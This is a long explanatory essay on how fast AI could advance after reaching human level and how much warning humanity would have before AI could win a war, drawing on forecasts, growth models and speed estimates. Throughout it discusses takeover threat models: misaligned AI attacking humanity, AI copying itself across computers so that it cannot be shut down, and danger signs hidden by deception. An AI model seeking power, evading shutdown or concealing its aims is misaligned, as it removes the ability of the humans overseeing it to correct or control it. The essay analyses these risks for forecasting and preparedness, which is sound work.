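# How fast AI could advance, and how much warning there would be before it could win a war

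## The question and the terms it needs

AI takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Nobody knows how long it would take. The length matters because people can stop a dangerous development only after they have noticed it, and stopping it takes time as well. If AI systems improved quickly enough, they might become able to defeat humans in an armed conflict before anyone had an effective countermeasure in place. The argument for taking that possibility seriously has five steps:

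1. AI works faster than people do.
2. AI does AI research, so it speeds up its own development.
3. The resulting ability converts into force, through money, hacking, weapons or control of machines.
4. The signs of danger come late, or stay hidden.
5. Governments and companies react slowly even when they have seen the signs.

People on the two sides seldom argue about all five. In *The Problem*, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expect human extinction unless governments intervene, rely on speed, feedback and hidden signs. They argue that computer hardware is far faster than neurons, that engineers and AI systems can rework software much more quickly than anyone can rework a brain, and that current training methods leave developers with "no reliable way to spot early warning signs".

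Informed forecasters disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (years of AI progress in months or less, driven by AI itself) will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Neither thought the difference was very large, since a 20% chance already calls for a plan. Other optimists see no credible near-term path to superintelligence (AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of the reasoning that speakers use in debates about AI risk, lists ten who held this view, only two of whom relied on the years it takes to build computing infrastructure. Denying that any such path exists has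 become harder to defend in the year since.

A different objection is that greater intelligence may not quickly produce military force. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) presents a simulation in which an ordinary agent and a superintelligent one test hypotheses to solve a problem. On a hard version of the task, with 75% noise, the superintelligent agent was 7.5 times faster, mostly because the ordinary agent wasted time on dead ends. The superintelligent agent needed 13 steps, compared with 12 on the easier version, and greater intelligence doesn't make a physical test run faster. This is a decent reason to doubt that intelligence alone would produce new weapons in days. It applies much less to an AI that breaks into computers or takes over existing weapons.

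The blog Bayesian Investor disagrees with MIRI about whether signs would come late or stay hidden. Its author is about 85% confident that AI able to convince most voters that AI is a bigger concern than nuclear weapons will come before AI able to conquer the world. This forecast is only about the order, so the gap could be five years or five weeks. Signs might also stay hidden without any deception by AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, regard the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. AI companies are best placed to measure this, and outsiders would have to guess from indirect signals.

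In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological development in under ten years, while institutions' decisions are still limited by the speed of human thinking and by official schedules. One of their examples is the US drug regulator, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because its rules require 15 days' public notice. Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He thinks people might well notice and correct AI systems that seek power in unintended ways, but he does not think this is guaranteed.

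### Spare time

All of these disputes bear on one quantity:

spare time = (moment AI could win) − (moment of convincing evidence) − (response time)

The moment AI could win is the date from which AI systems would defeat humans in an open fight, whether or not one takes place. Evidence is convincing when the people with the power to act accept that they must. Response time runs from that acceptance until an effective countermeasure is in place. The countermeasure comes too late if it is in place only after the moment AI could win.

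The warning period starts with the first evidence that would justify decisive action, even if no one heeds it, and ends when AI could win a war. If officials spend months doubting that evidence, they have that much less time to respond.

A long transition can leave no spare time, and a short one can leave some. Take two invented cases, with months counted from the start of takeoff:

| | Long transition | Short transition |
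|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff | 10 years | 2 years |
| AI could win | month 96 | month 20 |
| Convincing evidence | month 90 | month 8 |
| Response time | 9 months | 9 months |
| Spare time | −3 months | +3 months |

In the long transition, the evidence stays ambiguous for seven and a half years, and people respond three months too late. In the short one, a warning shot (an event of limited harm that reveals a much larger danger) comes in month 8, and people act on it in time. If the response took 13 months instead of nine, the short transition would end badly too.

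Speed still matters a lot. If a takeoff lasted only a few days, nothing people learned after it began could give them nine months, so they would need to be convinced, and largely prepared, beforehand. But weakness in one of the five steps can be offset by another. If the evidence comes very late, people can have too little time to respond even in a slow takeoff. One optimistic argument in *Why They Disagree* infers from slow infrastructure that there will be no fast takeoff, and from this that society will have time to observe, debate and respond. The second inference also needs premises about when the evidence will convince people and how fast they can then act. Pessimists need the same premises, because proof that an intelligence explosion is coming would not by itself show that nobody can respond in time.

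### Where the idea and its vocabulary come from

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the worry about advanced AI to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and eventually take control. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the hope that building such a machine early would secure human survival. In the central passage, quoted in Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called it the last invention people need ever make,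 provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many later quotations omit. He also thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date but may still have been right about the mechanism.

Good's argument covers the direction of change but not its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed three time scales in 2014. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his chapter on the subject, lists them: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom chose the divisions with human responses in mind. A slow takeoff would give people time to negotiate treaties, train experts and try one approach after another. In a moderate one, they could use existing institutions but would hardly have time to build new ones. In a fast one,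 almost everything would depend on earlier preparations.

Later writers changed what the labels mean. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, defines a slow takeoff as one that takes months or years, which Bostrom calls moderate. The chapter cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who likens slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster. When two people both expect a slow takeoff, one may mean a century and the other a couple of years, so it is safer to give the number.

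Speed is also separate from several things that people tend to associate with it. Carlsmith points out that a takeoff can be fast and still be continuous with earlier trends, spread across many developers, and driven by something other than AI improving AI. Continuity may matter as much as speed for how much warning there is. CeSIA treat continuity as a measure of surprise, because people can extrapolate a steep curve if it is smooth, but not a sudden jump.

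Good and Bostrom were both thinking of AI far above human level. Holden Karnofsky dropped that assumption in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if enough of them, perhaps hundreds of millions at the start, ran at once and worked together. By defeat he meant that people would be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. He assumed the AI systems were hostile and considered only whether they would win, so the post is not evidence that they would attack. If he is right that they would win, AI may become able to do so early in takeoff, before any superintelligence exists. He expects some warning signs but takes little comfort from them, because people in civil wars and revolutions also go from not fighting to fighting quickly once they see a chance to coordinate and succeed.

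### Four endpoints that forecasts confuse

Much apparent disagreement about dates comes from people dating different events. Sarma and colleagues give an example from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median answers for two similar-sounding events were 69 years apart: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Sarma and colleagues add that shared definitions do not remove all the disagreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that a timeline might refer to, from the first system with some given capability to the death of every human being. Four events matter most for spare time.

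If superintelligence is defined by performance on cognitive tasks, an AI could be superintelligent and still be unable to win a war, since it might be confined to one data centre and have no factories, money or allies. MIRI define the word more broadly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. On that definition, superintelligence and the ability to win a war would arrive at nearly the same time, so the definition leaves out the question of how long it takes to turn cognitive ability into military power.

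An AI passes one threshold when people can no longer shut it down. Carlsmith contrasts a lab that catches a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and switches it off with a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Humans might never eradicate those copies, even if the copies were nowhere near able to beat an army.

The endpoint in the formula is when AI could win an open conflict. This is close to what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough to dominate the world. An AI could do terrible damage without such an advantage, for instance by wrecking civilisation in an attack that also destroyed the AI.

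AI has visibly taken over. By then the date is of interest only to historians, if there are any.

Christiano's recent estimates show why the distinctions matter. He heads the Alignment Research Center and has joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he was speaking for himself. In his interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave superintelligence within a year "maybe a 1/3 chance" and put the risk of AI takeover in the same year closer to 10% than 1%. The takeover risk can be lower because superintelligence might arrive but not take over, at least within the year. The two estimates also rest on different conditions. The one-third chance assumes that developers do not slow down, and on that assumption he put the takeover risk at significantly more than 10%.

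The event that matters most to someone trying to prevent the outcome may not be any of these four. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues for planning around the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. The outcome would then be settled even if conquest took years. In another example, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the formula's terms, the response time has grown without limit while AI is still far from able to win a war. The formula uses ability to win because it is the more definite event, but its answer is too optimistic wherever the point of no return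 comes first.

### AI acting for itself, and people using AI

AI could win two different kinds of war. Misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might attack humanity. Or a government or company might use AI that obeys it to overpower everyone else.

A government can turn intelligence into military force sooner than an AI can, because it already has the soldiers, factories and legal authority that the AI would first have to acquire, and it does not have to escape anyone's control. A fast takeoff makes dominance by a single project more likely, CeSIA notes, because rivals may not have time to catch up with the leader. However, states have long practice in watching one another's armies and very little in watching for an AI system that works against its own developer.

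The human threat can also leave less time for dealing with the AI one. Christiano worries that security at the leading companies is too weak to keep their models and methods from being stolen. If they were stolen, a company that saw its own systems going wrong and wanted to stop would have to consider that a rival could continue with the stolen copy. The company would lose more by slowing down, and agreeing to do so would probably take longer.

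As of December 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic have produced hundreds of new mathematical results in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The evaluation organisation METR has found that the pace of AI progress has doubled. People still direct AI research, and forecasts differ widely. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

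## How much faster than people AI systems can think and work

AI systems have three speed advantages over people. A system can take each step of its reasoning more quickly, its owner can run many copies at once, and the copies can work day and night without waiting for colleagues to return to work. These advantages help with different kinds of work. A thousand copies can search a thousand databases in the time one copy needs to search one, but they can't finish a long argument a thousand times sooner if each step depends on the one before.

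### One system at a time

Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of independent test results from Artificial Analysis, reports that the model, which Anthropic released in September 2026, writes 62.2 tokens per second, or about 2,800 words a minute. Most adults read about 250 words a minute and type 40 or 50, so the model writes roughly 11 times as fast as people read and 60 times as fast as they type. Claude Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, writes 52.8 tokens per second, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* mentions a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times the standard speed. Models read faster than they write because they process a document's words in parallel. Opus 5 accepts up to a million tokens at once, which would take a person about 50 hours to read.

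The speed of human thought is harder to measure. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, uses a figure of 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, Fable 5.1 thinks about seven times as fast as a person, and Opus 5 in fast mode about 16 times as fast. The comparison is rough because much human thought isn't in words.

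The comparison also assumes that a model needs as many tokens as a person for the same work, but models often need far more. On programming tasks that take a person an hour, Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, while a person thinking at 380 words a minute would use 30,000. At 62 tokens per second, a single system would take between 27 minutes and four and a half hours to generate that many. This estimate is rough because it combines one model's speed with an older model's token use. On some tasks, such as translation, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person would. As *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* points out, nobody has good measurements of how many tokens a unit of useful work requires. Tokens per second also leaves out the time an AI agent spends waiting for programs to run.

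MIRI's comparison of chips with neurons has the same problem. Chips are far faster than neurons, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion arithmetic operations for every token. Chip speed alone is therefore a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks, which also depends on how many operations the thinking takes.

### Working around the clock

A week has 168 hours, and an office worker works about 40 of them. An AI system that never stops works about four times as many hours, even if it is no faster than a person. Its advantage can be much larger where tasks would otherwise wait in a queue for a person.

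Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw instrument files for one chemical sample and returned two finished analyses, in 23 and 19 minutes. A chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour, so the model was perhaps twice as fast. But the laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement. The staff had run a follow-up experiment in the meantime, and they handle one molecule at a time while other work comes up. Removing the queue would save far more time than speeding up the analysis.

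AI systems still need some handovers, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Opus 5 would fill its million-token limit after about five hours of continuous writing. It would then have to continue from a summary, much like a person starting the next shift, although it can write the summary in under a minute.

### How many copies

Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes that human-level AI could defeat humanity depends on very large numbers of copies. Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing such AI would need, he assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The same amount could run 300 million copies for a year, a number equal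 to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

He also assumed that the system would arrive around 2036 and could do almost anything a person can do from a computer. His estimate of the computing power needed to run one copy, 100 trillion operations per second, has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's figures imply that matching one person on the tasks GPT-5 could do takes between 3 trillion and 170 trillion operations per second. But the amount of hardware he assumed is still a long way off. Epoch AI put OpenAI's capacity for running models in autumn 2025 at about 10²⁵ operations a day, enough for 1.2 million copies by Karnofsky's estimate. He noted that a later arrival would make his numbers larger. By the same logic, if human-level AI arrives well before 2036, its initial population will probably be far below 300 million.

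A newer estimate starts from tokens. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the computing power of a single leading developer could already sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level in AI research. Their calculation is short:

10¹³ tokens a day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20 million researchers

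The first number is how much OpenAI could generate with the chips it uses to run models. The second is the average output of AI systems in runs of up to eight hours on a test of AI research tasks. The second number could be ten times too high or too low, so Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. "At least millions" refers to the lower end of that range.

These would not be 20 million separate systems working at human speed. If each system ran at Fable 5.1's 62 tokens per second, the total would break down like this:

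| Source of speed | Contribution |
|---|---|
| One system, in eight hours | the work of 3.6 researchers |
| 24 hours a day instead of eight | × 3 |
| Systems running at once | × 1.9 million |
| Total | 20 million researchers |

Almost all of the workforce comes from copying. This affects how soon it could finish its work, because copying helps less than any other advantage when steps must be done one after another.

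The calculation may overstate how much work AI systems could do. It assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than its predecessor, even after Anthropic cut the price of reusing stored text by 75%. A system that runs for eight hours has also not necessarily done a researcher's day of work. And OpenAI would have to turn away customers to free up its chips. On the other hand, the daily token figure is no higher than Epoch AI's estimate from a year earlier, so it may leave out a year of new hardware.

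Epoch AI, whose method Chan and colleagues follow, had estimated 7 million AI workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. It also divided OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, which gave 100,000. The highest of these figures is 3,000 times the lowest. Even the lowest is about ten times the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000, so both methods support the case for a very large AI workforce.

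How much the workforce could achieve is less certain. Chan and colleagues warn that additional researchers duplicate one another's work, that some valuable research is hard to split up, and that mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, however many there are. Copies of a single model probably also share its blind spots.

### A deadline at fifty times human speed

Suppose a law gives a company 72 hours to report a dangerous incident, and the AI involved thinks 50 times as fast as people. Before the report is due, the AI has the equivalent of 3,600 hours, or 150 days, of human thinking time. A human planner working eight hours a day would need 450 working days, nearly two years, to put in as many hours. The factor of 50 is an assumption about future systems. Fable 5.1 is about seven times as fast as people, measured in words, so the same deadline would give it the equivalent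 of about 22 days.

To show how such a gap would affect people, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the events of the past century happened ten times as fast while people thought at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Equivalently, events could keep their normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that he and his colleagues would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. This is one participant's judgement, but it is about a real decision, and it suggests that people with too little time make worse decisions as well as falling behind events.

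An AI that can do 150 days' worth of thinking in three days still has only three days to act. If its plan includes an experiment that takes a week, the result will come after the deadline.

### The part that does not speed up

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors help only with the part of a program that can use them. The same arithmetic, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any project:

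overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, and s is the speed-up of everything else. Suppose 20 days of a 100-day project are fixed. If AI does the other 80 days' work 50 times as fast, that work takes 1.6 days and the whole project takes 21.6, an overall speed-up of about 4.6 times. Even if AI did that work instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 5 times.

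| Share that cannot be accelerated | Overall, if the rest is 50 times faster | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 5% | 14.5 | 20 |
| 1% | 33.6 | 100 |

If AI can't speed up 20% of the work, overall progress is about as fast when AI thinks 50 times as fast as people as when it thinks 5,000 times as fast. Reducing that share to 1% would make progress much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. AI research also has slow steps, and Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more.

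Anthropic's work on protein design is an example of this law. The company asked Claude models to design small proteins that would attach to 15 target proteins, work that has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. The models worked on their own in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, and outside laboratories then found working designs for 14 of the targets. The laboratory tests still take weeks. To use invented but plausible numbers, if design used to take six weeks and testing takes four, cutting design to two days makes design 21 times faster but the whole cycle only 2.3 times faster.

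Amdahl's law limits how much a fixed plan can be sped up, but a clever worker can change the plan. Between 23% and 35% of Claude's designs worked, compared with the usual 10–15%. If better designs let a team stop after one round of testing instead of two, the team saves the time needed for the second round. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could similarly avoid long training runs if they keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Other delays, such as approvals and safety checks, exist only because people require them, and a company in a race may decide to skip them.

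Attackers and defenders don't necessarily face the same delays. Chan and colleagues observe that AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each person.

### A simulated superintelligence

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* contains the most explicit attempt to quantify this limit. In it, Hendrik Luuk of Pfizer simulates an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. There are 100 real hypotheses, some of which the agent can test only after confirming others, and Luuk mixes in useless ones. He defines intelligence as the probability that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one, and sets it at 0.1 for the ordinary agent and 0.9 for the superintelligent one. Each test takes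 the same amount of time for both agents.

He ran each version 100 times. The table gives the average time an agent took to make every discovery open to it. One unit is the time a digital test takes, and a physical test takes 100 units.

| Task | Ordinary | Superintelligent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: no useless hypotheses added | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
| Hard: 75% useless | 98 | 13 | 7.5 times |
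| Digital: 90% useless | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical: 90% useless | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

On the easy task, a random choice is often good enough, so intelligence helps little. Luuk concludes that intelligence gives a large advantage only when there is a lot to test, and that if testing is slow, progress will be slow for everyone.

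The advantage in these comparisons can't exceed nine times, because nine is 0.9 divided by 0.1. Luuk chose both numbers, so the ceiling is an assumption and isn't evidence about real AI. The superintelligent agent's advantage on the physical task was 55 times when he compared it with an agent that chose well only 0.9% of the time. The model also leaves out the speed advantages that this section began with, since its agents don't think faster, run as copies or test several hypotheses at once. Luuk replies that parallel tests don't shorten the wait for a decisive one, which is fair when each test builds on the last. He concedes that better instruments could make later tests much quicker, and that the simulation doesn't capture this.

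The simulation supports the claim that slow tests set a minimum time that better choices can't reduce. It also gives some support to the claim that approval delays slow AI systems down, since they made the superintelligent agent about five times slower on the digital task but the ordinary agent only 1.6 times slower.

The simulation's support for the conclusion in the paper's title is much weaker. On both tasks, limiting the agent's intelligence slowed progress more than approval delays did. On the digital task, the delays raised the superintelligent agent's time from 10.5 to 51.5, while replacing it with the ordinary agent raised the time to 90. On the physical task, the times were 1,846 with the delays and 8,753 with the ordinary agent. Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence means substantial delay in every scenario. He prefers other controls for two reasons that may be right but that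 the simulation doesn't test. Nobody could reduce a system's intelligence in the middle of a fast takeoff, and developers would resist limiting intelligence because a less capable system is less useful.

He also accepts that purely digital work is an exception, since tests there can be quick and run in parallel. This exception matters a lot for warning time because it covers hacking and much of AI research.

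### Twenty-one hours and a laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in a 21-hour search of DNA databases. The system comes with repeated stretches of DNA that resemble CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Even if each agent worked no faster than a person, the search's roughly 20,000 agent-hours would equal about ten years of full-time work for one person.

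The human and laboratory work still took much longer than 21 hours. Anthropic formed the research group in the spring and had to build a laboratory for it, according to its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Its scientists gave the agents high-level direction, and the group tests hypotheses through laboratory experiments. Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does or whether it would be useful.

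## How AI that improves AI could speed up its own progress

AI systems can do AI research, which produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI gets better at research, giving a company that runs it a larger and more capable research workforce. This workforce then builds better AI, which enlarges the workforce again.

Suppose a company's chips can run a million automated researchers, and these researchers find a way to halve the computing power each one needs. The company can now run two million on the same chips. Progress is speeding up if the two million find the next improvement of that size sooner than the first million found theirs, and slowing down if they take longer because the easy improvements are gone.

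I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from such a loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. The difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the workforce, or the loop may have to wait for something that AI can't supply.

### Software loops and hardware loops

A company can start using better software almost immediately, on chips it already owns. Better chips must first be manufactured, and making many more chips requires new factories, which take years to build. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on an explosion driven by software alone, while the stock of chips stays roughly constant.

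The slower loops look more dependable, though. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought put the chance that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements, but their order helps explain why people who doubt a software explosion often still expect AI to speed up over a decade or so.

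The loops can also help one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors made growth infinite (a singularity) within six years. A software loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore still start a longer acceleration. People would have years to respond instead of months, and they would probably see the factories being built.

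### The standard model

Most calculations about the software loop adapt a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of software, for instance how much research a fixed set of chips can do.
- L is research labour, the number of researchers at work, whether human or AI.
- λ (lambda) is the benefit of extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they duplicate some of one another's work.
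- β (beta) is the rate at which improvements become harder to find as software gets better.
- c is a constant that sets the starting pace.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A, and adjusting the constant, gives:

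growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ ÷ β. Each improvement raises the growth rate when r is above 1 and lowers it when r is below 1.

Here are two invented cases, both starting with software that takes six months to double:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.32, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6.3 months |
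| Third doubling | 4.5 months | 6.7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 9.9 months |
| All ten | 35 months | 78 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. Even in the fading case this takes six and a half years, so progress can still be fast by ordinary standards when r is below 1.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If λ were 1.5 and β were 1, r would again be 1.5, but the second doubling would take 4.2 months instead of 5.2.

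In the first case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into 46 months, at which point A would be infinite, which is impossible in reality. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because computing has physical limits and some problems have to be solved in sequence. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a range of a millionfold to ten million billionfold for how much efficiency could still improve after AI research is automated. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, this is 6 to 16 years' worth of progress. The runaway growth would end at that limit or earlier, but a great deal could happen first.

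### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate r from the period when people did the work. If software improves at a steady rate while the number of researchers grows, the extra researchers must be only offsetting the increasing difficulty. In that case, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input, or the number of times software doubles each time research input doubles.

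In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research input by the number of published papers. They measured output using estimates of how quickly better software had reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. They did this for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For language models, they also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing since late 2022. The growth rates they give for this second method imply an r of about 0.96.

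*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate, based mainly on the fall in computing needed to run AI rather than train it. This is closer to the quantity the model requires, because the computing needed to run AI determines how many automated researchers a company can have. The paper also lists an earlier estimate from computer chess.

| Basis of the estimate | Central r | Range |
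|---|---|---|
| Language models, by papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, by papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, by papers | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models, by OpenAI's inputs | 0.96 | – |
| Efficiency of running AI, by staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The ranges are 90% intervals for the three estimates based on papers and 95% intervals for the last two. Only the first range lies entirely above 1. The evidence is therefore compatible with either an explosion or a fade, but leans slightly towards an explosion.

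### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used the three estimates based on papers to work out how fast progress could become. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months because software improvements alone have recently doubled training efficiency about that often. The ninth doubling then takes about two weeks.

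About 17 months after AI starts doing all the research, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. This calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data. Reaching that speed would require software to become only about 360 times better, far less than the smallest limit on software improvement that Forethought considered.

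But the result depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. The next table repeats the calculation with λ set to 1 and the same first doubling of 4.5 months.

| r | λ | β | Time to a tenfold pace | Improvement in software needed |
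|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | 360 times |
| 1.89 | 1 | 0.53 | 15 months | 130 times |
| 1.39 | 1 | 0.72 | 23 months | 3,900 times |
| 1.07 | 1 | 0.93 | 7.6 years | 2 million billion times |

For the higher values of r, the answer stays between one and two years. With Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07, progress would speed up so gradually that it might well reach the limits of software first. An r just above 1 would therefore make progress accelerate, but not enough for a short transition.

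### How strong the loop is now

AI currently contributes to this loop by assisting human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much it would have to help for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. By their estimates, raising the score by one point requires algorithms to become about 15% more efficient, which in turn requires about 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each one-point gain increases research effort by at least 15%.

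Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual increase at 9% per point. Between February 2025 and the spring of 2026, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points, and its engineers reported in a survey that the newest model made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, which would make the true figure lower. But they also believe the benefit of each point has been growing, and an average over more than a year can hide a recent rise. Their estimate is decent evidence that the loop wasn't sustaining itself by the spring of 2026, but much weaker evidence about how long that will remain true.

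### Diminishing returns

The most familiar objection to an intelligence explosion is that ideas get harder to find. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. AI researchers have also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

The usual reply is that r already takes this into account. It measures whether the workforce would grow fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty, and most of the central estimates are above 1. This is a reasonable reply, but the estimates could be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill note that counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. Their measure of OpenAI's inputs also leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates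 leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these would also raise r. But computing power grew very quickly over the same years, and some apparent software improvements may have worked only because the computers were bigger. If so, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

A deeper problem with using history here is that economists tested the Jones model on growth of a few percent a year, while a software explosion would increase the workforce many times over within a few years. In the model, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any length of time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He argues that no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds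 of designing, building and testing.

Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and lets technology raise that limit over time. If the limit rises as quickly as the workforce, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than software improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly than software improves, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

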